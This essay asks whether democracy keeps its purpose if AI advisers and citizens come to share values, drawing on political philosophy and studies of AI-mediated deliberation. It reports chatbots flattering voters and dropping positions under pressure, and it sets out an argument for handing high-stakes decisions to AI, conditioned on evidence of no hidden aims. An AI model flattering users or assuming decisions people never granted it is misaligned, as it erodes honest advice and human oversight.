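# Democratic Self-Government if Advanced AI Systems Share the Same Values

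## What the question asks

Democratic self-government means that a people makes and revises the decisions that bind it, either directly or through representatives it can remove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* defines democracy as a procedure in which a group decides for all its members, with "a kind of equality among the participants" at some essential stage. One person, one vote is the simplest case. The same entry notes that one of the main reasons for having political procedures is to settle matters on which people continue to disagree. Schoolbooks tend to explain elections, parties and rights in the same way. People want different things but have to live under the same laws, so they need a way of deciding that the losers can tolerate.

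Voters have begun to ask AI systems political questions. Democratic institutions are usually explained as a way for citizens with different values to make decisions together. That explanation would no longer apply if AI systems came to hold the same values and the citizens who relied on them came to share those values. Whether the institutions would still serve a purpose depends on what they were for, which philosophers dispute, and on exactly what had converged, which is less obvious than it sounds.

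### Institutions that presuppose difference

James Madison gave the classic statement in *The Federalist 10* (1787), an essay defending the proposed United States Constitution. Madison worried about faction, meaning a group of citizens, whether a minority or a majority, whose common passion or interest runs against the rights of others or the good of the whole. He wrote that one could remove the causes of faction by destroying liberty or by giving every citizen "the same opinions, the same passions, and the same interests". He thought destroying liberty would be worse than faction itself. Making everyone alike was impracticable, because people reason fallibly, self-love biases their opinions, and unequal abilities produce unequal property, which sets creditors against debtors and landowners against manufacturers. Madison concluded that government had to control the effects of faction, above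 all through a republic so large and varied that no single interest would easily form a majority.

Later constitution-makers have worked on the same problem. HennyGe Wichers, in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* (2026), lists opposition rights, minority protections, judicial review and a second chamber as devices that keep several views in political standing after one of them has won. Five institutions turn up again and again in explanations of this kind, and each presupposes a difference of its own:

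- Competitive elections: citizens rank the candidates or programmes differently, so somebody has to count.
- A legal opposition: the losers still disagree after the count, and may be the majority next time.
- Federalism, the division of powers between national and regional governments: what people want varies from place to place.
- Minority rights: a majority may want something that harms the people outside it.
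- Two legislative chambers: the same population, represented once by head count and once by region, say, can produce two different majorities.

Each of these institutions does more than manage differences between people. An opposition watches the people in office for theft and incompetence, and a second chamber catches badly drafted laws. Like-minded people would still want both jobs done.

Madison called it "impracticable" to give every citizen the same opinions, passions and interests. AI might put that in doubt, though perhaps only for part of the list. If most people consulted AI advisers with the same values, their opinions could plausibly grow closer. It is harder to see how the advisers would give a debtor the same interests as a creditor.

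### A vote on the consumption tax

Suppose a country is about to vote on cutting the consumption tax that pays for its state pensions. Every voter has an AI adviser supplied by one of a handful of companies. The adviser will explain the proposal, estimate its effect on the voter's household and, if asked, argue the other side or recommend a vote. The voter is free to ignore it, the ballot is secret and the count is honest.

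Nobody in this country has let an AI system decide anything. That would be a further step, called a handoff, in which people transfer high-stakes decisions to AI systems. In the tax case, people would let a system set the rate.

The scenario is only slightly ahead of current events. Wichers reports that in Japan's lower house election of early 2026, parties responded to anger over rising prices by promising to cut the consumption tax, but a significant minority of voters doubted the idea, partly because the tax funds social programmes. A new party, Team Mirai, learned about that minority with the help of an AI chatbot that received more than 38,000 questions and collected over 6,000 suggestions. The party chose to represent these voters and won 11 seats with almost 7% of the vote. Voters also consulted general-purpose chatbots. The Star's *Voters use AI to pick candidates in upcoming polls*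 (2026) describes a 42-year-old man in Tokyo who asked ChatGPT about the candidates' chances in his home constituency and about the effects on education expenses. He sometimes felt that it was telling him what he wanted to hear, so he instructed it to advise him as a neutral third party, and then went to hear the party leaders speak in the street.

### What the voters disagree about

A quarrel over a tax cut mixes several kinds of disagreement, and AI advice could dissolve some of them far more easily than others.

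Some of it concerns values, meaning what someone holds to be good or right for its own sake. Must the state keep its promise to people who paid in for forty years, whatever that costs everyone else? How should we weigh relief for a poor family this winter against the security of old people in ten years? Is it fair to leave the debt to people not yet born?

Much of the rest concerns facts, and there voters rely on judgments. A judgment is a belief about what is true or which option is best, and it can be correct or mistaken. Shops may or may not pass the whole cut on to their customers. Extra spending may win back some of the lost revenue, or almost none. The pension fund may run short in five years or in thirty. An adviser could be very useful on these questions but could also be wrong about them.

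A judgment about which option is best depends on both empirical facts and normative ones, meaning facts about what is valuable or what ought to be done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the example of a parliament deciding whether to spend more on health. Philosophers dispute whether there are any normative facts for voters to get right.

People also have different interests, meaning whatever makes their own lives go better. A pensioner with no savings loses if the fund shrinks. A low-paid worker who spends every pay packet gains from lower prices, and a rich man with a private pension is hardly affected either way. These three could agree on every moral question and every forecast and still stand to gain or lose different things. Madison thought that hardly any law gave a majority more temptation to trample on justice than one that divides up taxes,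 since every shilling the majority loads onto the minority is "a shilling saved to their own pockets".

The ballot directly records only a voter's preference, which is her ranking of the cut above no cut or the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) calls a preference a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to an agent and compares one thing with another. A voter's preference depends on her values, beliefs and interests together. Two voters who both hold that nobody should be poor in old age will vote differently if one expects the pension fund to survive the cut and the other expects it to run out of money. Two voters with very different values may both favour the cut, one because she wants a smaller state and the other because he objects to a tax that takes a larger share of a poor household's income than of a rich one's. So preference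 diversity, the extent to which members of a society rank options differently, can stay high even when they share values, and people whose values differ can still rank the options the same way.

AI researchers have often failed to distinguish values from preferences. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) criticizes work on what AI systems should aim at for this, and adds that a standard training method, in which people rate a model's answers, treats deep moral commitments and passing tastes alike. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences are built out of values, norms and reasons, so they are evidence about values but only a proxy for them. According to *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), values are supposed to be what people really care about, while preferences depend on how people currently understand their options. A preference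 can therefore change with that understanding while the underlying value stays the same. An adviser that convinces a voter the pension fund is sound may change her vote without changing her values, and an observer who saw thousands of votes shift together could easily mistake this for a change in values.

The voter's own question is also ambiguous. *Jury Theorems* asks whether a presidential election is about who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences. Similarly, when a voter types "how should I vote on the tax?", her AI adviser could answer from her interests, her values, or some view of the public good that came out of its training, and the answers might well differ.

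### What it means for an AI system to have values

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines frontier AI as the most capable AI models, general-purpose or specialised, and the systems developers build on them. The definition sets no threshold of size or computing power, so which models qualify changes as the technology advances. The advisers in the tax vote run on general-purpose frontier models. A company trains such a model on vast amounts of data, then trains it further to respond in the ways the company wants.

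*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a common definition of "alignment" as making sure that an AI's goals, values and behaviour are the ones its creators or operators intend. It adds that scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals or values today's frontier systems have, if any, so alignment research in practice concentrates on behaviour. The safest way to speak of an AI system's values is therefore to mean only that, across many questions and many ways of wording them, the system consistently favours some outcomes over others, whether or not it cares about them.

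Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates the technical problem of how to make a system reliably act on values from the normative problem of which values to put in and who has the right to choose them. In his view, the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, rather than to identify the true moral theory. In the tax vote, if all the advisers lean the same way on what the young owe the old, part of the reason may be decisions that a few companies made in training.

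### Four things that convergence might mean

Value convergence is the movement of separate agents towards the same values. The sentence "AI systems converge on shared values" does not say who ends up agreeing with whom, and people who use it may have any of four situations in mind:

1. The AI systems agree with one another.
2. Citizens come to agree with the AI systems.
3. Citizens come to agree among themselves.
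4. Everyone agrees on what is in fact right.

It is easy to slide down this list without noticing. None of the four entails the next.

AI systems can agree with one another while many citizens disagree with them. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* cites an investigation in which The Economist compared 25 frontier models with the World Values Survey, a large international poll. The models' values were often more extreme than those of the average respondent in the 88 countries surveyed.

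AI systems that give identical advice do not necessarily share values. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Sho Miyazaki and Andrew Hall (2026) gave invented voter profiles to five models from three companies during the Japanese election campaign and collected 36,300 responses. When a profile included a left-leaning position, all five models shifted towards recommending the Japanese Communist Party, although other parties held the same positions. On economic questions, including the consumption tax, the shift was weaker and spread over more parties. Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to what the models could read, because the party leaves its website and newspaper open to the programs that gather pages for AI companies, while major Japanese news outlets block them. Compared with the actual vote, all the models also under-recommended several parties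 that did well, including Team Mirai, when profiles stated no position. The experiment did not measure how many real voters asked a chatbot for advice or followed it.

Citizens can agree with AI systems without agreeing with each other. As the man in Tokyo had noticed, if every adviser flatters its user, every citizen agrees with an adviser and the country stays as divided as before. Even when the advisers are all alike, they can widen disagreement by moving some citizens further than others. Suppose we score each voter from 0 to 10 by how heavily she weighs pensioners' security against relief for families now, and all the advisers are at 2. Two voters start at 10 and 9. After a year of conversations, the first has moved to 9 and the second to 3. Both are closer to the advisers, but the gap between them has grown from 1 to 6. Citizens will agree with each other if the systems agree with one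 another and every citizen agrees with them completely, but those are strong assumptions.

A whole citizenry can agree and be wrong. Gabriel points out that studying what people believe cannot settle what they ought to do, because they could be mistaken. The free citizens of ancient Athens, for example, broadly accepted slavery. Some philosophers would object that there is no fact about what is right, so a people cannot be wrong about it. But distinguishing agreement from correctness does not require a grand theory of moral truth. *Jury Theorems* allows that the standard of correctness could be one a society has constructed for itself, as long as it was in place before the decision. A poll could show that citizens agree, but not that what they agree on is right, and it would be most tempting to stop voting if it were right. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, the commentator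 Andy Masley calls politics that aims to discover the true values "homogenizing democracy", and contrasts it with a pluralist kind that gives people with wildly different beliefs some influence over how they are governed.

### Three views of what democracy is for

One view is that democracy exists because free people keep disagreeing. They may disagree because people who reason well still reach different moral and religious views (John Rawls's "reasonable pluralism"), or because genuine values conflict and cannot all be realised together (Isaiah Berlin's value pluralism). A second view, instrumentalism, is that only the quality of its results can justify a form of government. According to a third view, who holds power matters, and citizens should share it as equals and enjoy non-domination, which means not being subject to a power that could interfere with them at will, even if it never does.

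*Democratic AI is Possible* (Aviv Ovadya, Kyle Redman and colleagues, 2025) sorts the common justifications similarly, into better decisions, equality and protection from domination, and the legitimising of power. Legitimacy gives an authority the right to make binding decisions, which is different from making good ones. A government could choose the best possible tax rate and still have no right to impose it.

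The example changes if every voter and every adviser favours the tax cut. To someone who thinks democracy exists because people disagree, the vote then seems to serve little purpose, unless people with shared values can still disagree about forecasts, money, or which value gives way when two conflict. An instrumentalist will want to know whether the unanimous answer is correct, and has a reason to doubt it. If the voters all took it from the same source, their votes are correlated and tend to be right or wrong together, so a million of them may carry little more information than one. Someone who cares about power will ask who can reverse the cut if the pension fund fails, and who controls the advisers.

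Two factual questions bear on all three positions: whether AI systems' values are converging at, all, and whether their agreement spreads to the people who use them. It also matters whether people would arrive at the same values if they reflected on them long and carefully, with good advice, which is an older philosophical question.

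## First view: democracy exists because people disagree

Isaiah Berlin (1969) argued in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, a lecture he first gave at Oxford in 1958, that politics would end if people agreed on the ends of life. Only questions of means would remain, and he thought "experts or machines" could settle these technical questions much as engineers or doctors settle theirs. He considered and rejected the objection that even a society of saints would have laws and a constitution to argue about. The philosopher Gregory Kavka later defended that objection.

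Isaiah Berlin, John Rawls, Jeremy Waldron and Chantal Mouffe supply most of the case that democracy exists because people disagree. All four expect disagreement to last, and Berlin also did not want everyone to agree on values. They expect it to last for different reasons, so AI advice that undermined one writer's argument might not affect another's.

### Berlin on values that conflict

Berlin gave examples of his value pluralism in an address that The New York Review of Books printed in 1988. He wrote that "total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs", and that rigorous justice is incompatible with mercy. Someone who puts justice first can still understand a person who puts mercy first, and can see that something of value is lost whichever gives way. He did not mean that values are matters of taste, like a preference for coffee or champagne, which leave people nothing to discuss.

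He thought clear-cut answers were impossible in principle, "even in an ideal world of wholly good and rational men", so he didn't blame their absence on ignorance either. Even if an adviser told voters exactly what the tax cut would take from pensioners and give to poor families, the voters would still have to choose.

Berlin also observed that values clash inside a single person, which is hard to reconcile with his remark about experts and machines. Everyone in a country could value both security in old age and relief for the poor, and each citizen would still feel torn between them. For only technical questions to remain, people would have to agree in every case on which value should give way and by how much, which is far more than people ordinarily mean by shared values.

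His argument supports freedom of choice more directly than it supports elections. He warned that democracy is "logically uncommitted" to individual liberty, since a majority can oppress people as thoroughly as a king can. He suggested that the chief value of political rights for liberals may be that they protect a private area no government may enter.

### Rawls on why free people do not converge

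Rawls needed a weaker premise. He did not have to decide whether true values conflict, or whether moral questions have a single right answer, because he argued that free people would fail to agree on the answer even if there were one. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he listed six causes of this failure, which he called the burdens of judgment. They all apply to the tax vote:

1. The evidence is complicated and points in different directions, as forecasts for a pension fund usually do.
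2. People who agree on which considerations matter can still weigh them differently.
3. Concepts are vague. Everyone can name a clear case of "need", but hard cases call for interpretation.
4. A person's whole experience of life shapes how she reads evidence and weighs values, and in a modern society, with its many occupations and communities, people's experiences differ widely.
5. Different kinds of moral consideration support each side. It is hard to set a promise to the old against the hardship of the young and reach an overall verdict.
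6. No set of institutions has room for every value, so a society has to select some and give up others. Here Rawls comes close to Berlin.

Selfishness, prejudice and stupidity also make people disagree, but a society might hope to overcome those through education. The burdens of judgment affect even people who are reasoning as well as anyone can. Rawls therefore expected the variety of moral and religious views to last as long as free institutions did, and in *Public Reason Revisited* he called it a basic feature of democracy. He thought a society could stay united around one doctrine only if the state used force, as medieval Europe did with the Inquisition.

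AI advice would reduce some of these burdens more than others. Good advisers could sort through conflicting forecasts for everyone, but they could not make "need" precise without deciding what it ought to mean. Differences in people's experience may shrink the most. Rawls took it for granted that people in a modern society lead very different lives, but their lives would have much more in common if they all talked to similar systems every day from childhood.

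### Waldron and Mouffe on agreement about justice

Rawls hoped that citizens with different religions and philosophies could still agree on principles of justice for the institutions they share. Waldron, a legal philosopher, thought this too hopeful. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he argued that people also disagree in good faith about justice and rights, and that discussion does not resolve these disagreements. Rawls and Waldron differ over how far disagreement extends, and Eoin Daly, a law professor at the University of Galway, observes that liberal and republican theorists mostly dispute only what people disagree about or how much.

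Waldron named two "circumstances of politics", the conditions that make politics necessary. Citizens feel a need for "a common framework or decision or course of action", and they disagree about what it should be (quoted in Latham-Gambi, *The Circumstances of Politics*). For example, a country needs a single consumption tax rate, but its citizens disagree about what the rate should be. They wouldn't need to vote on it if they all agreed, or if each household could choose its own rate. Waldron thought majority voting was a fair way to settle such disagreements because it gives each person's opinion equal weight. He opposed letting judges strike down laws in the name of rights for the same reason, since citizens also disagree about what rights people have.

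In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism?* (1999), the Belgian political theorist Mouffe argued that every consensus is the result of a temporary victory and leaves somebody out. When the winners present it as what all reasonable people accept, those left out have no legitimate way to fight it, so they express their anger in worse ways. She wanted citizens to treat opponents as adversaries, fighting their ideas but never questioning their right to defend them. Adversaries in her sense share a commitment to liberty and equality but fight over what those words require.

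Suppose the advisers in the tax vote were honest and never made factual mistakes. Berlin would expect the choice between pensioners and poor families to remain painful. Rawls would expect voters to weigh the two differently. Waldron would care little about why they differed, as long as the country had a fair way to decide. Mouffe would be most suspicious if the country announced an agreement, and would want to know whose objections had disappeared.

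### Wichers on losing

In Noema in September 2026, Wichers draws on Berlin to argue that democracy's merit is that it "institutionalizes losing". If a tax cut passes, its opponents keep their seats, their newspapers and their chance at the next election, and nobody has to admit they were wrong.

Wichers argues that an AI system, by contrast, has to optimise for something, such as agreement or satisfied customers, and whatever its designers choose will favour some values over others. The designers do not stand for election, and the people whose values lose out have no seat from which to object. Publishing the code would not help, because people could read the designers' choice but still not contest it. Wichers concludes that better training cannot fix this, because the problem is having an objective at all. Her main example is a system that Google DeepMind built to help people agree.

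### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) named their system the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. They tested it on 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, most of whom they recruited through an online platform.

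A typical group had five members, who never spoke to one another. Each member spent five minutes privately writing an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then drafted sixteen statements for the group. A smaller model used each member's written opinion to predict how that member would rank the statements. The system ran a simulated election on the predicted rankings, using a voting rule that stops near-identical statements from splitting the vote. The members saw the winners of several such elections, ranked them, and wrote private criticisms of the top-ranked statement. The system used the criticisms to write new statements, which the members also ranked. Finally, each member chose between the best early statement and the best revised one. Each question took about fifteen minutes.

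To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators received some training and a generous bonus for every statement of theirs that the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement over the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators were amateurs, and their statements were about twenty words shorter, but the machine's statements still received higher endorsement after the researchers adjusted for length.

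The result most relevant to democracy is that groups were less divided after the sessions. Before and after each session, participants rated how far they agreed with positions such as "Taxes are too high". The researchers scored each group by the gap between its two sides, so that a group split 80% to 20% scored 60. The score rose by about eight points on average. In the first set of groups, the proportion in which everyone took the same side, however weakly, rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. When the members of other groups read and rated one another's opinions without mediation, they did not converge. Human mediators seemed to have much the same effect as the machine in the rounds where their statements won, so the convergence may come from mediation in general. Participants reported no change of view in 60% of rounds, and in 30% they said they had moved closer to the group.

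The results on minorities are mixed. In divided groups, the minority made up 29% of members on average. By the researchers' measure of meaning, minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Yet the majority gained supporters in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority in only 20% to 26%.

The last test was a virtual citizens' assembly, in which a representative sample of 200 people met online over three weeks. Separate groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them opinion shifted in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinion on Brexit did not move. Separate groups might shift together because deliberation helps people find what they have in common, or because a single mediator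 is influencing them all. Tessler and colleagues found no statistically significant link between the slant of the machine's statements and the changes of view. However, their estimate pointed towards a link and was imprecise, so they could have missed a small slant.

### After 2024

The machine ran on Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, and no law depended on what the groups agreed on. The designers' follow-up paper, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, asks whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real. It also warns that with very large groups, a system seeking endorsement might write bland, uninformative statements. It suggests dividing a thousand residents into a hundred tables of ten, finding common ground at each table and then merging the results in stages, so that people can inspect each step.

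Later work on AI mediation is less encouraging. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review, describes a study in which people given information about AI-enabled deliberation became less willing to take part, especially if they were sceptical of AI, although the study did not show them any actual AI output. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three decided how to allocate money to charities, some with an AI facilitator and some without. Participants without a facilitator felt just as satisfied and just as well heard as those with one.

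*Habermolt* (2026) starts from a different complaint, that people still have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops. Its remedy is to have AI representatives deliberate for them. A group could then reach a consensus that few of its members had thought much about.

### Did the designers decide what democracy is for?

Wichers objects that the designers answered the biggest question, whether democracy should aim at consensus, "before anyone logged on". She quotes the political scientist Nicolás Palomo Hernández, who finds that the machine "overemphasises the desirability of agreement", and the philosopher Henrik Skaug Sætra, who fears that people will assume its statements are neutral and stop examining them. She also points out that participants had no control over the agenda. A language model generated the questions, and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive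 comments.

Even the name is open to challenge. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a paper by Volpe, who argues that Habermas never wanted people to organise deliberation around reaching consensus.

The designers anticipated some of this. They wrote that "a plurality of views may persist" after deliberation, and that people might endorse a statement because it records their disagreement fairly. In the follow-up, they define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it deeply. They add that a system could equally well write that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and that it should never "collapse opinions into a forced perspective". Wichers replies that designers can acknowledge lasting disagreement without designing for it.

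She is right about the machine as built, which looked for the statement that most people would endorse. But she confuses endorsing a statement with changing one's opinion when she says that its designers built it to move people towards agreement. They trained it to write statements that people would endorse, and measured separately whether anyone's opinion had changed. Her claim that every AI system must share the fault also seems too strong. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) tested an AI assistant that suggested how to phrase messages in divisive online conversations. When one person had the assistant, the other rated the conversation more highly. Both also became more willing to let political opponents express and argue for their views, though neither changed position on the policy.

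That assistant also had an objective, so Wichers can still say its designers made a choice. But they chose a goal that leaves the argument open, as the designers of a parliament do when they write its rules of debate.

AI tools designed to support dissent can also have drawbacks. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 96 people in 24 groups. In one version, the AI produced counterarguments to the majority, which improved the atmosphere. In another, members of the minority could privately send the AI their objections, which it paraphrased and posted anonymously. Those members took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied.

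### Keeping questions off the ballot

If the purpose of democracy is to let people who differ live together, voting on everything can defeat that purpose. Masley, who contrasts pluralist with "homogenizing" democracy, imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, where the Muslims want to buy land for a mosque. If the town votes on every new building, he expects the mosque to lose, because most voters believe it would teach a false religion. The procedure would be democratic, but it would let one group decide, based on its own religion, where another group may worship. Masley's pluralist democracy avoids this by limiting what the majority can decide. He thinks deliberation works well for particular government decisions, but he distrusts the hope that a truly democratic society would talk until its members no longer disagreed about values.

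Berlin would have agreed, since he wanted limits that neither a ruler nor an assembly may cross. But Waldron's work suggests that the townspeople may also disagree about which questions belong off the ballot. If judges decide, a few people's opinion about rights overrides everyone else's, and if voters decide, the Catholics win again. People who share the first view of democracy therefore disagree about how to protect minorities, even though protecting them is one of the view's main attractions.

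If citizens' values converged completely, no one in the town would still want a mosque. The protection would burden no one and seem pointless until somebody converted to Islam and wanted one.

### Is agreement itself the problem?

It is not obvious that anyone who holds this view should object if advisers persuaded the whole country to support the tax cut. All four writers accept some kinds of agreement. Berlin noted "a great deal of broad agreement" between societies about right and wrong, and rejected any compromise over slavery. Rawls wanted citizens to share principles of justice, and the political opponents Mouffe calls adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality. Waldron treats disagreement as a condition that people have to cope with, like scarcity, and his argument gives no reason to restore it if it disappears.

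But the need to act together might remain even if citizens agreed. In the published version of his article, *Jeremy Waldron and the Circumstances of Politics* (2020), Latham-Gambi argues that this need is the more fundamental of Waldron's two circumstances. He thinks Waldron's case relies on the idea that citizens express something worthwhile when they affirm their commitment to a political community. Like-minded citizens could still affirm that commitment.

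Berlin did once condemn agreement itself. In the 1988 address he said that in a society where everyone accepted the same goals, the moral and spiritual imagination would "no longer speak at all". He seems to have assumed that people could agree so completely only if they had stopped thinking. That is a guess, and AI advice might lead people to agree that completely while they continue to think.

Rawls's position also depends on how a society comes to agree. He predicted that only force could hold a society to one doctrine, but citizens who freely consult AI advisers are not being forced. If a free country came to share one doctrine through such advice, his followers would have to give up the prediction or argue that relying on a few companies' systems is a kind of pressure he had not foreseen.

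Mouffe's claim is harder to test. She expects every consensus to exclude someone, and the consensus against slavery does exclude people who would like to own slaves. Few people would want to include them, so her claim needs a further principle to identify which exclusions are unjust.

This leaves agreement that somebody has imposed or engineered, which is a narrower target and harder to recognise. AI systems often abandon a position when a user insists, and *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) proposes checking whether a system changes its position because of a new argument or merely because of pressure. One could apply the same test to voters. The Habermas Machine does fairly well on it, since its revised statements respond to written criticisms and, according to the follow-up, participants almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt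 a view. But the test can miss influence by omission. A voter may have sincere reasons for supporting the tax cut and hold them only because her adviser never mentioned other considerations.

It is easier to check whether people can still change course. Someone who comes to doubt the tax cut should be able to say so in public, find allies and force another vote, whether or not the original agreement was engineered. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026), which discusses cooperation between people and AI systems, likewise puts more emphasis on how a society selects and reselects its arrangements than on whether it converges on one. But in a country where everyone agreed, nobody would be using these rights to challenge a decision, and sooner or later someone would propose abolishing them to save money. Their defenders could no longer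 point to existing disagreement, so they would have to argue that people might change their minds or that what everyone agreed on might be a mistake.

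## Second view: democracy is a means to good decisions, which AI might make better

An instrumentalist would judge a proposal to abolish unused democratic rights by its results. If the country saved money and nothing worse followed, she would have no complaint. In *Is Democracy Like a Hammer, a Painting, or a Person?*, the political philosopher Jason Brennan (2016) treats democracy like a hammer, which we value because it drives in nails and would gladly swap for a tool that did the job better. By contrast, we value a painting partly for what it expresses and who made it, and many philosophers hold that a person is an end in herself. According to Georgetown University's summary of his book *Against Democracy*, Brennan thinks citizens have a right to competent government, much as defendants have a right to a fair trial, but no fundamental right to a share of power.

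One can get from this view to rule by AI in a few steps:

1. A society ought to have whichever form of government would bring about the best results, out of those it could actually have.
2. Some results are better than others, no matter who decides or how.
3. An AI system could make reliably better political decisions than voters and their representatives.
4. Putting a reliably better decision-maker in charge brings about better results.
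5. People could tell that they had such a system.
6. So once they have one, they should let it decide.

This argument doesn't require citizens to share values. But if they did, they would no longer disagree about which results are good, and it would be much easier to persuade them of the conclusion.

### Why results might be all that matters

The philosopher Richard Arneson (2019) defends the first premise in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*. He calls any political regime a tool and says we should use impartial moral principles to judge it entirely by its consequences, compared with those of the alternatives. On this view, a dictatorship with miserable results would still be the right choice for a country if every alternative would turn out slightly worse. Arneson thinks democracy usually does better than the alternatives in modern conditions.

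The result an instrumentalist cares about most might be people treating one another as equals, rather than wealth or happiness. Arneson argues that democracy would not always secure that result either. He imagines Northern Ireland in the mid-twentieth century, with a permanent Protestant majority that passes laws subordinating Catholics while every Catholic can still vote.

Arneson's main example is a group of five strangers stranded high on a mountain so steep that they have to rope themselves together. Three are experienced guides. The other two know nothing about mountains but demand an equal say because the decisions affect everyone equally. Arneson sides with the guides because he thinks nobody has a right to take part in a decision if doing so makes the decision worse and harms others. One might object that people accept things in an emergency that they wouldn't accept otherwise. Arneson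 replies that there would still be no right to a vote even if the mountain were so tall that the five spent their lives climbing down it.

The example is persuasive partly because all five want to get down alive and the guides have already brought other people to safety. Citizens who shared the same values would also want the same thing, but they might not have anyone with a record like the guides'.

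Arneson himself rejects the fourth premise, that putting the better decision-maker in charge produces better results. Experts might write better laws and still leave people worse off, because having the vote may make citizens more public-spirited and more willing to cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists improvements in participants' character among democracy's instrumental benefits. An instrumentalist could therefore admit that an AI system would choose a better consumption tax and still want people to vote on the tax. Brennan would not be persuaded, because he reads the social science as showing that political participation tends to make people more biased and meaner.

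The second premise is also open to dispute. *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* points out that instrumentalists assume someone could identify the ideal outcome independently of the democratic process. Anyone who thinks a tax rate is right because a fair vote chose it will reject that assumption, and therefore the argument.

### Lechterman's perfect politician

Replacing politicians with AI had supporters even before chatbots worked well. *The Perfect Politician*, by the philosopher Theodore Lechterman, cites a 2021 survey in which 51% of Europeans favoured replacing at least some politicians with AI. The figure was over 75% in China and 31% in Britain.

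Lechterman discusses several proposals, including two that try to give people what they prefer. The physicist César Hidalgo would give each citizen a personal bot that learns her views and negotiates laws with everyone else's bots. The writer Jamie Susskind imagines a "data democracy", in which a central system uses people's purchases, travel and searches to infer what they want. Lechterman objects that what people do online may reveal their vices more than their values, and that neither scheme leaves much room for public debate, where people find out whether their preferences withstand criticism.

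He then imagines a system he calls the algocrat, which would govern by its own judgment of justice and the common good. It would have read everything, including research on the biases in that material. It would know what citizens preferred and decide for itself when those preferences should count.

Today's systems are biased, and people can hack or manipulate them. But Lechterman argues that once engineers had overcome such problems, a consistent instrumentalist would have to accept a moral obligation to hand decisions to the algocrat. That follows if the algocrat does better on everything an instrumentalist counts, including any benefits voters get from voting, but not if it only makes better laws.

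Lechterman doubts that a rival theory could justify keeping democracy. Many philosophers value democracy because unequal power marks some people as superior to others. But the algocrat would not be a person. It would not live among citizens or expect privileges from them, so obeying it might not place any citizen below another, though the people who owned or maintained it might still rank above the rest. Lechterman concludes that leading theories may imply that democracy would be obsolete, and that anyone who finds this troubling needs better arguments for democracy. One possible argument is that people would feel alienated in a society they had not made themselves, even if it served their interests. He is unsure how much this matters, since many people might accept some alienation in return for far less injustice.

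### The case for handing over

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues that people should build something close to the algocrat. He would eventually give most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reason carefully about ethics and revise their values when they meet good arguments. He expects such systems to be more intelligent and faster than people, which would matter if technology were changing very quickly. He also expects them to be more virtuous, because developers can aim to make them so, while human evolution was not directed at virtue. He suspects he would already prefer the decisions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to those of most presidents, if Claude were coherent enough to hold the office.

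He does not want AI systems to simply preserve what people value now. Forethought, the research organisation where he was a visiting scholar, says he thinks this would be "a cosmic-scale catastrophe". He argues that nearly all past societies tortured prisoners, fought needless wars or oppressed people for their race or religion, and that it would be suspicious if ours were the first to make no comparable mistake. He adds that we would be horrified if the ancient Egyptians had imposed their values on everyone who came after them. He thinks our own mistakes may include ignoring the suffering of wild animals, and that we may go on to ignore digital minds, which he expects to make up nearly all future minds.

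Bentham's Bulldog also thinks that getting ethics slightly wrong could waste most of what the future might contain. Totalism ranks populations by their total welfare, while critical-level theories hold that an extra life improves the world only if its welfare is above some threshold. If the way to get the highest total were to create vast numbers of people whose lives were barely good, a critical-level theorist could think the totalist's ideal world worse than an empty one. The totalist might think the critical-level theorist's ideal world had achieved 1% of what was possible. Much of his case depends on his guesses that a good compromise between moral theories would be worth less than a tenth of the best world, and that a world nobody steered would be worth less than a tenth of the compromise.

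His worry applies to a country whose citizens have come to share their AI advisers' values. Nobody would be left to object if the country then wrote those values into its constitution or the systems that run it.

He sets six conditions on AI systems before people hand over to them:

- Alignment: there is strong evidence that the systems have no hidden aims, for instance because they behave well when they could get away with behaving badly.
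- Philosophical aptitude: they want to find moral truths and sometimes reach views that people do not hold. Surveys of professional philosophers could help to establish how good they are.
- No lock-in: they go on revising their values, and do not try to fix the ones they happen to have.
- Coherence: their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
- Intelligence: they are clever enough for the decisions in question, and vastly cleverer than people before they take over most decisions.
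- Testing: they have made good low-stakes decisions, such as running a company, and there has been a period in which people made the high-stakes ones in consultation with them.

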